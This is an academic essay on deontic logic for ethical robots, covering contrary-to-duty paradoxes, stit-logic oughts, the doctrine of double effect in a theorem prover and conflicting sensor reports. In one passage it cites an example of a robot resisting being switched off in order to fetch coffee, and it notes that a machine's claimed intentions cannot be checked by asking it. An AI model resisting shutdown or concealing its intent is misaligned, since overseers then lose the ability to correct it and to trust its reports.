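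Suppose a shelf is about to fall on the patient in the corridor, and the robot could shield him but would be crushed. A designer might class shielding him as heroic, but Asimov's first law makes it a duty, because a robot may not let a human come to harm through inaction. The hierarchy can express this difference, but it does not settle the conflict between the nurse's order and the patient's safety, because obeying her and sparing him are both classed as obligatory.

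## What should a robot do once a duty has been broken?

Even a hospital robot that never breaks a duty will work with people who do. If a surgeon misses an operation, for instance, the robot has to act in a situation that should not have arisen. Bringsjord and colleagues named this as a threat to their own method. Robots also break duties. In a simulation by Waldner and colleagues, a robot arm pushed its cube into the forbidden centre cell.

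A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that comes into force when someone violates another duty. For example, a borrower ought to return a library book on time, and ought to pay a fine if she doesn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that we need such duties because most people neglect their primary duties now and then, and it still matters what they do next. These rules are easy to state in English, but some ordinary sets of them become contradictory when written in standard deontic logic (SDL).

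### The surgeon who does not operate

The standard example is Chisholm's paradox. Bringsjord and colleagues retell it with a surgeon called Jones, where s means that Jones performs life-saving surgery and t means that he tells the patient he will.

1. Os. It ought to be that Jones operates.
2. O(s → t). It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → O¬t. If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
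4. ¬s. He does not operate.

All four could easily be true together, and Bringsjord and colleagues would bet that this has happened in some hospital. But in SDL they lead to a contradiction:

5. Os → Ot, from 2 by axiom 2.
6. Ot, from 1 and 5 by modus ponens.
7. O¬t, from 3 and 4 by modus ponens.
8. ¬O¬t, from 6 by axiom 3, which contradicts 7.

Like the conflicting sensor reports, the contradiction created by the surgeon's missed operation would let a robot that acts only when it can prove an action is permitted do anything.

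Rewriting the sentences does not help. If sentence 2 becomes s → Ot, it follows from sentence 4 alone, and so does "if Jones operates, he ought to set fire to the ward". If sentence 3 becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1, and so does the opposite instruction, O(¬s → t). Dropping axiom 3 removes the formal contradiction, but Jones still has both a duty to tell the patient and a duty not to, and the remaining rules then make every act obligatory.

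They also combine Os and O¬t into O(s ∧ ¬t), a duty to operate without telling the patient. Logicians call such a result the pragmatic oddity. For example, you ought to keep a promise, and you ought to apologise if you break it, but it does not follow that you ought to keep it and apologise for breaking it.

### When does a conditional duty become an actual one?

Steps 6 and 7 derive an actual duty from a conditional one in different ways. Step 6 uses deontic detachment. Jones ought to operate, and he ought to tell the patient if he operates, so he ought to tell the patient. Step 7 uses factual detachment. Jones does not operate, and he ought to keep quiet if he does not operate, so he ought to keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* explains that nobody can accept both kinds of detachment without restriction, so logicians have tended to choose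 one.

Both kinds of detachment have awkward consequences. Suppose a robot ought not to hit a patient, but ought to hit him slowly if it hits him. With unrestricted factual detachment, a robot that is going to hit him has a duty to hit him slowly, even while it could still stop. With deontic detachment alone, a robot acting for Jones ought to tell the patient about an operation that will not take place.

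A common compromise is to apply factual detachment only once the condition is settled. While the robot can still stop, it has no duty to hit anyone. If it can no longer stop but can still slow down, it ought to slow down.

Keeping track of times or agents is not enough by itself to avoid the contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which a neighbourhood ought to have no dogs, and no warning signs if there are no dogs. If there are dogs, there ought to be signs, and there are dogs. Nobody acts in this version, and the dogs and signs are there at the same time, but the same contradiction follows. Thomason, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that the paradox has no single solution because it poses several separate problems, including how unconditional oughts depend on context and how to formalise conditional ones.

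### Conditional duties in Horty's logic

Horty's logic has a separate operator for conditional duties, written ⊙([α cstit: A]/B), which means that α ought to see to it that A, given B. In the version that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use, checking whether such a formula is true takes three steps.

1. Discard any choice of α's on which B is false in every history.
2. Compare the remaining choices within each background state, as for the dominance ought, but count only the histories where B is true.
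3. Check whether every choice that no other choice beats guarantees A.

Suppose Jones decides at a single moment whether to operate and whether to tell the patient, so each of the four boxes below is one of his choices. The values are illustrative.

| | Tells the patient | Does not tell the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Operates | 10 | 7 |
| Does not operate | 0 | 3 |

The best choice overall is to operate and tell the patient, so Jones ought to do both. Given that he does not operate, only the bottom row counts, and silence is better there by 3 to 0, so ⊙([Jones cstit: ¬t]/¬s) is true. Given that he operates, he ought to tell the patient. These obligations are consistent even on the history where he does neither, because he has no unconditional duty to stay silent.

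By contrast, the plain conditional ¬s → ⊙[Jones cstit: ¬t] is false on that same history, because its ought still depends on a comparison of all four boxes, and the best of them is to operate and tell. If Jones does operate, the plain conditional is true, but only because its condition is false. "If Jones does not operate, he ought to set fire to the ward" would be true for the same reason.

In this logic, a conditional duty becomes an actual one when its condition, B, is settled, meaning that B is true in every history through the moment. Considering only the histories where B is true then excludes none, so the comparison that determines the conditional duty is the same as the one that determines the actual duty. Suppose that Jones lets his slot in the operating theatre lapse and then speaks to the patient. By then it is settled that he will not operate, so he has an actual duty not to tell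 the patient that he will.

The logic does less well, however, when a surgeon speaks to the patient before operating, as surgeons normally do. Suppose that Jones speaks in the morning and decides at noon whether to operate. Telling the patient may lead to a value of 10 or 0, and keeping quiet may lead to 7 or 3. Neither choice dominates the other, so in the morning he has no duty to do either. Even his duty to operate begins only at noon, because nothing he can do in the morning guarantees that he will operate then.

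A robot that speaks for Jones would be in the same position. It would have two conditional duties but could not turn either into an actual duty until he decided. It could use a forecast of what he will do, but *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) calls an adequate set of axioms for conditional duties that depend on beliefs "a complicated open problem".

The logic also has an unwelcome result after noon. Every settled fact counts as something an agent ought to see to, so Jones then "ought to see to it" that he does not operate at noon. The formula that records his failure is true only at noon, when he still had a choice, so a robot that reasons only about the present moment would find no violation to report afterwards.

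### A list of what to do next

Defeasible deontic logic, in which some rules override others, lets a designer write the fallback duty into the original rule. The conclusion of a rule can be a chain such as b₁ ⊗ b₂ ⊗ b₃, where ⊗ is the compensation operator. At first b₁ is obligatory. If the facts include ¬b₁, then b₂ becomes obligatory, and if they also include ¬b₂, so does b₃. The surgeon's duties need two rules:

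- j₁: needs_surgery ⇒_O operate ⊗ ¬tell
- j₂: operate ⇒_O tell

Suppose the patient needs surgery and Jones does not operate. Under j₁ he had a duty to operate, which he has violated, and he now has a duty not to tell the patient that he will. The other rule applies only if he operates, so there is no conflict. The pragmatic oddity does not arise either, because each obligation in this logic attaches to a single statement or its negation, never to a combination such as "operate and do not tell".

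Waldner and colleagues gave their simulated arm two duties: the cube ought not to be in the centre cell, and if it is there, it ought to leave. When the second duty applies, the planner changes the cube's goal to the nearest legal cell. Partway through a run, they ordered a return to the starting cell. This order also ended any permission to use the centre, so a cube already there could suddenly be in violation. They report that the duty to leave repaired such violations without lowering the arm's success rate.

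The operator suits a cube that has to leave a cell or a borrower who has to pay a fine better than it suits Jones. Waldner and colleagues value the logic because an agent can violate its initial obligation and "still remain within the law". On that reading, a surgeon who skips a life-saving operation compensates for it by keeping quiet. A designer can avoid this by writing a separate rule, ¬operate ⇒_O ¬tell, which creates the same duty to keep quiet without treating silence as compensation.

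The cube case has a similar loophole. If a robot is always allowed to make up for entering the centre by leaving it, it could use the centre as a shortcut. The arm's rulebook closes this loophole by banning the centre outright, so every entry is a violation even if the cube leaves at once.

Compensation also depends on what counts as a fact. If a designer enters a forecast as a fact, the fallback duty takes effect while the robot can still fulfil the original duty. A robot with the rule "do not hit the patient ⊗ hit him slowly" would have a duty to hit him slowly as soon as it predicted a collision, even if it had time to stop.

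### Pricing each broken norm

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, published this month, keep conditional norms separate from the duties that follow from them. ("Doxastic" means that the logic also covers beliefs.) A designer writes each conditional norm explicitly, as O(A | B) for an obligation or F(A | B) for a prohibition. Two axioms then turn it into an actual duty or ban:

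- (O(A | B) ∧ B) → OA
- (F(A | B) ∧ B) → FA

The surgeon's duties become Os, O(t | s) and F(t | ¬s). Adding ¬s, that Jones does not operate, gives Ft, so he must not tell the patient that he will. Ot cannot be derived, because the logic has no deontic detachment. None of the three duties follows from the others or from the facts, so a false condition does not create spurious norms about setting fire to the ward.

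A norm's condition may itself be about a duty, so a designer who does want the duty to operate to imply a duty to tell the patient can add O(t | Os). Telling the patient is then both obligatory and forbidden, but in this logic that is not a contradiction, and nothing else follows from it.

The robot gives each norm a positive weight, adds up the weights of the norms each option would violate, and picks the option with the lowest total. Suppose the duty to operate has weight 5 and the two norms about telling have weight 2 each.

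| Option | Norms violated | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Operate and tell | none | 0 |
| Operate and do not tell | O(t \| s) | 2 |
| Do not operate and do not tell | Os | 5 |
| Do not operate but tell | Os, F(t \| ¬s) | 7 |

Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that violating both a primary duty and its fallback is always worse than violating the primary duty alone, whatever the weights. So in this example, if Jones does not operate, silence is always the better option.

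But the weights matter when norms interact in other ways. Suppose the patient is unconscious, so nobody can tell him anything, and the designer has given the duty to operate a weight of only 1. Operating without telling him then carries a penalty of 2, and leaving him without surgery carries a penalty of 1. A robot surgeon with these weights would not operate, because it could not tell him about the operation.

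The detachment axioms are also unrestricted. The logic has no moments or histories, so it cannot express the difference between "Jones is not going to operate" and "it is too late for Jones to operate". If a robot is going to hit a patient, a duty to hit him slowly follows even while the robot can still stop. The weights prevent a bad decision here as long as stopping is an option, because stopping violates nothing, but an overseer reading the list of derived duties would still find a duty to hit him.

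Engesser and Ciabattoni chose simplicity over expressive power. Obligations apply only to single statements, so "operate or find another surgeon" would need its own symbol. They show that, under certain conditions, a program can efficiently translate the robot's choice into weighted MaxSAT, a standard problem for which fast solvers exist. They have not yet implemented the translation.

### Does the original duty survive?

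The patient will probably still need surgery the next day, and none of these repairs determines whether Jones still has a duty to perform it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas study this question in Horty's logic because a self-driving car's duties change as it drives. In their example, someone who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow and does not go today ought to go tomorrow. They look for general principles that would give such results.

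Here "next A" means that A is true at the next moment of the history, and "eventually A" means that A is true now or at some later moment. One plausible principle is that a duty about the next moment is still a duty when that moment comes:

⊙[α cstit: next A] → next ⊙[α cstit: A].

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give a counterexample in which the agent makes a suboptimal choice and reaches a moment where it no longer has the duty. For instance, a robot ought to go to the pharmacy so that it will have a painkiller at the next moment, but it takes the lift to another floor. It can't have the painkiller when it reaches that floor, so it is reasonable that it has no duty to have it then.

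Their next principle allows for this by adding that the agent can still do what it ought to have done:

(⊙[α cstit: eventually A] ∧ ¬[α cstit: eventually A] ∧ next ◇[α cstit: eventually A]) → next ⊙[α cstit: eventually A].

This principle also fails. An agent that ought to ensure that A happens eventually, and does not ensure it now, may no longer have that duty at the next moment, even if it can still fulfill it then. In the counterexample, the agent can still bring A about at the next moment, but the optimal choice there does not guarantee A.

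Suppose a robot ought to see to it that a patient gets a painkiller. Delivering it at once is worth 10, but the robot waits until its battery is nearly flat. It can still deliver the painkiller, but it would then stop in front of a fire exit, so delivering it is now worth only 4. Recharging is worth 6, but the painkiller will be no use by the time the robot is ready. The robot now ought to recharge, and its neglect has removed its duty to deliver, although it could still deliver and the patient is still in pain.

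In both counterexamples the agent makes a choice that is not optimal. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a letter, a*, which is true when the agent's choice is optimal, and prove

(⊙[α cstit: next A] ∧ a*) → next ⊙[α cstit: A].

This principle is valid, but almost trivially. If the robot ought to ensure that A is true at the next moment, every optimal choice guarantees A at that moment. The robot makes one of those choices, so A is true at the next moment on every history in that choice. An agent cannot choose now between histories that divide only later, so every history that passes through the next moment belongs to the choice the robot made. A is therefore already settled when that moment arrives. Whatever the robot does then guarantees A, so it "ought" to see to it that A, in the same empty sense in which Jones ought to see to it that he did not operate.

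*The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) discusses the principle that an obligation must be violable, so its opposite has to be possible. The paper traces the idea to von Wright, who held that there are no vacuous obligations. If Horty's ought had to satisfy this principle, the robot would have no duty to see to what was already settled, and the theorem about optimal choices would be false. Saying that the robot has no such duty seems more accurate, because it has nothing left to do.

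Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also prove a principle for agents that make poor choices. Suppose the agent ought to ensure that A is true now or B is true next, but it ensures that A is false. If it can still ensure B at the next moment, then it ought to do so at that moment. The duty to visit the relative tomorrow is an example. The principle holds only in models where, whenever the agent has ruled out A and can still ensure B, every optimal choice guarantees B.

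The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but designers can check it. In the battery example, they would have to make late delivery worth more than recharging, perhaps by valuing the patient's pain relief more highly. If a blocked fire exit is worse than the pain, they can instead write the remaining duty into a rule such as "deliver the painkiller ⊗ call a nurse". The robot would then recharge, but it would also have a duty to get the patient help.

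## Do a robot's duties depend on what it knows and intends?

A robot brings a painkiller to a patient and doesn't know whether he has already had a dose. If he has, a second would harm him and the robot ought to withhold it. If he hasn't, the robot ought to give it to him. In Horty's logic, the robot has one of these two duties, but it can't tell which. The logic is a reasonable standard for a later inquiry, when everyone knows the facts, but it doesn't help the robot decide what to do without them.

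### Betting on a hidden coin

Horty set out the difficulty in three puzzles, which *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) retells. In each, one agent puts a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it. A second agent, α, can then bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. The puzzles differ only in what α wins.

| Puzzle | Right bet | Wrong bet | No bet |
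|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 | €0 | €5 |
| 2 | €10 | €0 | €10 |
| 3 | €10 | €0 | €0 |

The coin is already on the table when α acts, so α is either at the moment with heads up or at the moment with tails up. The dominance ought applies at each moment separately, as if α could see the coin.

In the first puzzle, the only optimal choice is to bet on the side the coin shows. Whichever side that is, α ought to bet, and α knows this, even though betting may win it nothing and not betting pays €5 for certain. In the second puzzle, the sensible choice is not to bet, because that pays €10 for certain. But the right bet also pays €10, so both choices are optimal and α has no duty to refrain from betting. In the third, α knows that it ought to win but not how to, so the duty doesn't help it choose.

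Horty's own solution uses types of action, so that betting on heads counts as the same type of action at both moments. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept that this solves the puzzles, but object to two side effects. First, agents in Horty's models can't know which action they are performing. Second, moments that an agent can't tell apart must offer the same types of action, and no finite set of axioms can express this condition.

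### Objective and subjective oughts

One proposal distinguishes two oughts. The objective ought is Horty's dominance ought, which is true of A when every optimal choice for the agent α at the actual moment guarantees A. The subjective ought compares choices across every moment that α can't distinguish from the actual one.

1. For a choice K at m and an indistinguishable moment m′, find K's counterpart at m′, written [K]ₘ′. It contains the histories through m′ that α can't tell apart from those in K. For example, betting on heads when the coin shows tails is the counterpart of betting on heads when it shows heads.
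2. K′ is subjectively at least as good as K if, at every such m′, no history in [K]ₘ′ has a higher value than any history in [K′]ₘ′.
3. A choice is subjectively optimal if no other choice is strictly better in this sense.

Then:

m/h ⊨ ⊙ₛ[α cstit: A] if and only if [K]ₘ′ ⊆ |A|ₘ′ for every subjectively optimal choice K at m and every moment m′ that α cannot distinguish from m.

The models must also ensure that an agent can't tell apart histories that belong to the same choice, and that moments it can't tell apart offer it matching choices. Under these conditions, if an agent subjectively ought to see to it that A, it always knows that it ought to, and it can knowingly bring A about.

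In the first puzzle, each bet pays 10 at one moment and 0 at the other, while not betting pays 5 at both. No choice beats another at both moments, so α has no subjective duty to bet. In the second, not betting pays 10 at both moments, so α ought not to bet and knows it. In the third, each bet is better than not betting at one moment and equal to it at the other. α therefore has a subjective duty to bet, but no subjective duty to win, because neither bet wins at both moments.

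The same method applies to the steam valve, in the version where closing it is worth 8 either way, and leaving it open is worth 0 if the technician is in the room and 10 if she isn't. This time she has already gone in or gone home, and the robot can't tell which. The robot objectively ought to close the valve if she is inside and leave it open if she isn't, but it has no subjective duty to do either, just as it had no duty under the dominance ought when she was still free to choose.

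### Duties that depend on probabilities

The robot has a duty in this case only if it has some idea of how likely the technician is to be inside. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, by the same two logicians, adds a third ought, which depends on the agent's beliefs. In this sense, an agent ought to see to it that A when A is a consequence of every choice that maximises expected value, calculated with the agent's own probabilities. Conditional probabilities are basic in this logic, so an agent can still revise its beliefs after learning something it had given a probability of zero. The usual definition of conditional probability would require dividing by zero in that case.

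The robot now has a duty to close the valve if it thinks the probability that the technician will enter is above 0.2, the same threshold as in the first valve calculation. At exactly 0.2 it has no duty either way, and below 0.2 it ought to leave the valve open. Expected act utilitarianism, a logic applied to learning agents, also ranks choices by expected value.

The severity of the injury now also matters, which it did not under the dominance ought. Changing the injury's value from 0 to minus one million lowers the threshold from 0.2 to about two in a million. The robot would then have to close the valve unless it was almost certain that nobody would be there, which seems right for a machine that controls steam.

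But beliefs can be false. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give an example based on the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic will kill him unless his stomach has been empty for at least eight hours. He ate a full meal an hour before he arrived, but his chart is wrong. The anaesthetist relies on the chart, and the patient dies. They conclude that she caused his death but is not culpable, and that she was justified in thinking she ought to give the anaesthetic.

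A robot in her place would have had a belief-based duty to give the fatal injection and an objective duty not to. An overseer can therefore use the belief-based duty to check whether a robot reasoned well from its information, but also has to check the charts to find out whether its patients are safe.

### Ten miners and two shafts

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) presents a newer logic, a deontic action model logic, that applies a similar idea directly to actions, and tests it on the miners' puzzle. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Flood water is coming, and the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live, but if they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and one miner drowns.

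This is the first betting puzzle with 9 in place of 5. Objectively, the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, so they know they ought to block one shaft or the other. Under the dominance-based subjective ought, they have no duty. Most people would say they ought to block neither shaft.

In Cignarale's logic, Oᵢ(α | A) means that agent i ought to perform action α under condition A. The formula is true if A holds after α and no other available action has a higher expected value. An action's expected value is the average value of the worlds the agent considers possible after it, treating them as equally likely.

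| Action | Miners in left shaft | Miners in right shaft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block left shaft | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block right shaft | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers therefore ought to block neither shaft, but this conclusion depends on the equal weights. If they were 95% sure that the miners were in the left shaft, blocking it would be better because it would save 9.5 miners on average. Equal weights also mean that, with just two possible worlds, the valve robot ought to close the valve (8 against 5) whether the technician comes in every hour or once a year. Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work.

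The logic also produces conflicting obligations when options tie for best. In the first betting puzzle, all three options have an average of 5, so α ought to bet on heads, ought to bet on tails and ought not to bet. Cignarale accepts multiple and often conflicting obligations as a normal feature of deontic logics and doesn't offer a way to resolve the conflicts. The belief-based stit ought avoids them because it requires only what all the best choices have in common.

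Cignarale also provides axioms from which a prover could derive such duties, but one needs correcting. It makes Oᵢ(α | ¬A) equivalent to "α is possible, and Oᵢ(α | A) is false". If α is possible but not the best action, both ought-formulas should be false, but the axiom makes the first true because the second is false. A prover could then derive a duty to block the left shaft. The axiom should also require α to have the highest average.

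A second example concerns what one agent ought to tell another. Alice is about to treat a patient. One drug almost always works, but is useless if the patient has a certain allergy. A second drug works 40% of the time, with or without the allergy. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so the first drug has an average value of 50 and she ought to give it. Bethany knows that the patient has the allergy. If Alice knew this too, the first drug would be worth 0 and she ought to give the second. Under the logic, Bethany therefore has a duty to tell Alice. A robot with access to the patient's records could have the same duty to a robot that hands out drugs.

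### A logic with beliefs and intentions

An agent's intentions may matter as well as its knowledge. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord represent both in the deontic cognitive event calculus, which adds operators for mental states to the event calculus. The event calculus is a first-order logic of actions, times and fluents, which are facts that can change, such as whether a valve is open. Each mental-state operator takes an agent and a time. For example, B(a, t, A) means that agent a believes at time t that A. The operators K and I express knowledge and intention in the same way.

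The obligation operator also takes a condition:

O(a, t, A, happens(action(a, α), t′))

This means that, at time t and under condition A, agent a has a duty to perform α at time t′. Putting "not" before "happens" makes it a prohibition. The operators can contain one another, so a formula can represent a robot knowing what a nurse intends, or believing that it has a certain duty.

Encoding such operators in ordinary first-order logic can lead to contradictions. *On automating the doctrine of double effect* gives the example of a detective who knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, but doesn't know that the killer is Moe. Moe owns the knife. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, replacing "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" produces a contradiction. The group's prover, ShadowProver, prevents this by treating each statement about a mental state as a single symbol whenever it calls a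 first-order prover.

In the calculus, if an agent has a duty under some condition, and believes both that it has the duty and that the condition holds, then it knows that it intends to do its duty. An agent that intends an act also perceives that the act happens. Agents know what they perceive, and what they know is true. Together, these rules imply that an agent that recognises a duty carries it out. The hospital proof of 2006 needed a separate premise for this.

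That is a strong assumption about any real machine. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) lists akrasia, or giving in to temptation against one's principles, among the things researchers have modelled in the calculus. A model of akrasia would have to weaken at least one of these rules.

### Double effect, clause by clause

The doctrine of double effect is a principle for judging acts that have both good and bad effects. Dennis and Fisher's smart home, which failed to evacuate its occupants, followed one version of it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalised a fuller version in *On automating the doctrine of double effect* in 2017. In their notation, Γ is the agent's background knowledge, σ is the situation, and H is the last moment considered. Each fluent f has a utility μ(f, y) at each moment y. An act α by agent a at time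 t complies with the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

- F1: The act is not forbidden. Γ does not prove O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)). (The printed formula has an extra "not" before O, which would let forbidden acts through.)
- F2: The net benefit exceeds a positive threshold γ. For each moment from t + 1 to H, add the utilities of the fluents that α starts and subtract those of the fluents that it ends. The total over all these moments must be greater than γ.
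- F3a: The agent intends at least one good effect, and F2 would still hold without the other good effects.
- F3b: The agent does not intend any bad effect. Γ does not prove I(a, t, Holds(f, y)) for any bad fluent f that α starts, or that the agent intends to end any good fluent that α ends.
- F4: No bad effect is a means to a good one.
- F5: The agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to perform the act.

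The formalisation omits F5 because F5 requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is hard to automate.

An act passes F1 if the code doesn't mention it, whereas the 2006 proposal requires a proof that the act is permissible. F1 and F3b also require that certain statements have no proof, which a prover can't always establish because its search may never end. In practice, a robot would have to stop searching after a while and assume that no proof exists.

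For F4, the prover must test whether one effect is a means to another. It removes from Γ every formula that mentions anything involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then no longer occurs, the bad effect was a means to it. For example, suppose a stone hits a window and the window breaks. Without the stone, the window would not have broken, so the stone's hitting it was a means to breaking it.

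Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this definition "far from perfect". Suppose a robot wakes a nurse so that she can treat a patient, and she is tired. Removing everything about the nurse also removes the treatment, so the definition counts her tiredness as a means to the treatment, even though her tiredness doesn't help the patient and the two only happen to involve the same nurse. F4 therefore forbids the robot to wake her.

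### Two trolleys

The formalisation was tested on two well-known cases. In both, a runaway trolley is heading towards two people who can't get out of the way. In the first case, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second there is no switch, but the agent can push that person in front of the trolley, which will stop the trolley and kill the person. Each death has a utility of −1, and γ is 0.5.

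Switching the trolley passes. It is not forbidden, it saves two people and kills one, and the agent intends to save the two but does not intend the death. To check F4, the prover removes everything about the person on the side track. The trolley still leaves the main track and the two still live, so the death is only a side effect.

Pushing meets the same conditions before F4. But if the prover removes everything about the pushed person, nothing stops the trolley and the two die. That person's death is therefore a means of saving the two, so the doctrine forbids pushing.

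| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating events without the act | 0.591 seconds | 0.602 seconds |
| Simulating events with the act | 1.116 seconds | 0.801 seconds |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 seconds | 0.055 seconds |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b for both cases together took another 0.57 seconds, bringing the total to just over four seconds. That would be too slow for a robot standing at the switch, but its designers could check such cases in advance.

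The doctrine can also apply to acts that a machine allows a human to perform. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes two simulations of an AI system that controls whether guns can fire. In the first, the AI locks an attacker's gun, and in the second, it lets the police shoot him to save four officers. ShadowProver took less than a second to prove that the AI must lock the attacker's gun, and three seconds to prove that it must not lock the police's.

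Under this definition, the AI prevents a person from achieving a goal if it knows what the person wants, how they intend to get it and which action would stop them, and then performs that action. The proof is quick once the system has this information, but finding out what a stranger in a car park intends is much harder, and the simulations don't test whether the system can do it.

### Does a machine have intentions?

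One objection is that a machine's "intention" is only what its designers wrote down. In the smart home, Dennis and Fisher represented intention as a list of each action's intended consequences. In the trolley cases, Γ included a duty to save the two people, and the prover derived the intention from that duty.

Two machines can do the same thing with different intentions, so one can comply with the doctrine of double effect while the other violates it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies, but an observer could not tell them apart by their behaviour. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that nobody can check a system for compliance if its inner workings are completely hidden. Asking it what it intends would mean trusting its answer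 to be true.

They also argue that a utility function is not enough to determine what an agent intends. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to do it, because they know it is out of reach.

The best reply to the objection is that some encoded intentions control what a machine does. A planning program searches for actions that achieve a stated goal, so changing the goal changes its behaviour. It is reasonable to call that goal the program's intention, whoever wrote it. A label that only the checking software reads is different, because it could be false without affecting the machine's behaviour. Systems that maximise a reward may have no explicit goal, so designers would have to specify one or infer the intention some other way.

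*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in terms of the agent's own beliefs about causes and effects, so a robot's intentions can be inferred from those beliefs. In one example, a robot surgeon operates on a patient, who dies. The surgery was a cause of the death, but the robot intended to save him. The definition also covers intermediate goals, so a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to resist. Designers still need an accurate account of what the machine believes, but they don't have to list its intentions by hand.

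The doctrine itself is also disputed. *SHAPE* (2023) notes that views differ on how much intent matters to ethics in general. Some philosophers who think intent matters find the ban on harmful means too strict. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect allows harm to be a means to a good end as long as the agent does not intend the harm.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reply that ordinary people's judgements follow the doctrine. They cite a 2007 study of moral dilemmas in which many participants made choices that fitted it, whatever their ethical views or background, and they say the doctrine is central to many legal systems. This is a good reason to expect people to accept a robot that follows the doctrine, but it doesn't show that the doctrine is right. They also cite a 2015 experiment in which people judged such situations differently when a robot was involved, so the evidence about humans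 may not apply to robots.

Neither objection affects the trolley results much. The two trolley cases differ only in F4, which is about causes, and a designer who dropped both clauses about intention would get the same verdicts. Intention makes the difference in cases like that of the two cars. The car that likes killing dogs is dangerous even if it made the right choice this time, and knowing each car's intention may help to predict what it will do next.

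### When other agents' reports conflict

Even a robot with a perfect ethical principle may receive contradictory information. The adjudication method that Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2021 keeps each report inside a belief operator. If a drone reports that someone is both inside and not inside a building, the adjudicator believes only that the drone believes a contradiction, so it can't use the contradiction to prove that every act is permissible.

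The adjudicator then rates how strongly it believes a statement A:

- Level 1: At least one other agent believes A.
- Level 2: Believing A is also more reasonable than withholding judgement.
- Level 3: Believing A is also more reasonable than believing ¬A.
- Level 4: Every agent believes A.

Other things being equal, a view is more reasonable if more agents hold it.

In one example, soldiers want to know whether to destroy a former hospital that terrorists may be using to prepare an attack. The adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect, and only F2, the net-benefit clause, is in doubt. F2 holds only if the building contains terrorists and no civilians.

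| Report | What it implies about F2 | Adjudicator's belief that F2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone finds nobody inside | fails | level 3 |
| Faulty low-altitude drone contradicts itself | no judgement | level 2 |
| Radar finds two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | holds | level 1 |
| Repaired low-altitude drone sees two civilians with a car engine | fails | level 3 |

The adjudicator concludes that the soldiers should not destroy the building. ShadowProver took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds to process each report. (After the second report, one drone believes that F2 fails and one withholds judgement, so a plain count would give level 1 instead of 2. This does not affect the final result.)

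Bringsjord and colleagues implemented only part of the reasoning and assume that the devices have already turned what they detect into formulas. They argue that well-known impossibility theorems about combining votes and judgements don't apply to their method, because the adjudicator weighs the agents' arguments. But the levels in this example depend on how many agents hold each view.

Counting in this way gives the right answer here for a bad reason. The final level 3 comes from two drones that both report that F2 fails, but for different reasons. The first reports that the building is empty, while the second detects two people inside. The radar also shows two people, so the first drone is almost certainly wrong, but its report still counts. If the adjudicator considered each fact separately, it would find two reports to one that the building is occupied, and a tie on whether the people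 inside are attackers. It would then have no proof that F2 holds, and a robot that needs this proof before acting would not destroy the building.

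## If every robot does its duty, is harm avoided?

Two delivery robots reach opposite ends of a hospital corridor that is only one robot wide. Each can go or wait, and has to choose before seeing what the other does. If one goes and the other waits, a delivery gets through and the outcome is worth 1. If both wait, it is worth 0. If both go, they collide, and it is worth −10.

| | Right robot goes | Right robot waits |
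|---|---|---|
| Left robot goes | −10 | 1 |
| Left robot waits | 1 | 0 |

Under the dominance ought, the left robot's duty depends on how its two choices compare against each choice of the right robot. If the right robot goes, waiting is better, by 1 to −10. If the right robot waits, going is better, by 1 to 0. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are optimal and the left robot has no duty to do either. The same is true of the right robot. Both robots can therefore go, and collide, without breaking a duty.

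Either robot was able to prevent the collision by waiting. As with the steam valve, changing the size of the penalty would make no difference, because going is always better when the other robot waits.

The penalty does matter if what a robot ought to do depends on probabilities. Suppose the left robot thinks that the right one will go with probability p. Going then has an expected value of 1 − 11p and waiting has an expected value of p, so the left robot ought to go if p is below 1/12. But the right robot can do the same calculation. If each has seen the other wait on 19 of the last 20 occasions, and so estimates a 1/20 chance that the other will go, then each ought to go. If both do, they collide.

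If each robot chooses by the worst case, both wait and the collision is prevented. But they may wait forever, and if one of them is carrying a patient's painkiller, the patient may be left in pain.

### What the robots ought to do together

Horty (2001), in *Group Oughts*, extends his account of what an agent ought to do to groups of agents. The formulas, which Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, sets out, need only one new idea. A group's choice consists of one choice by each of its members, and contains the histories that are compatible with all of them. The background states are the choices of everyone outside the group, and the definitions of dominance and optimality stay the same. For a group G:

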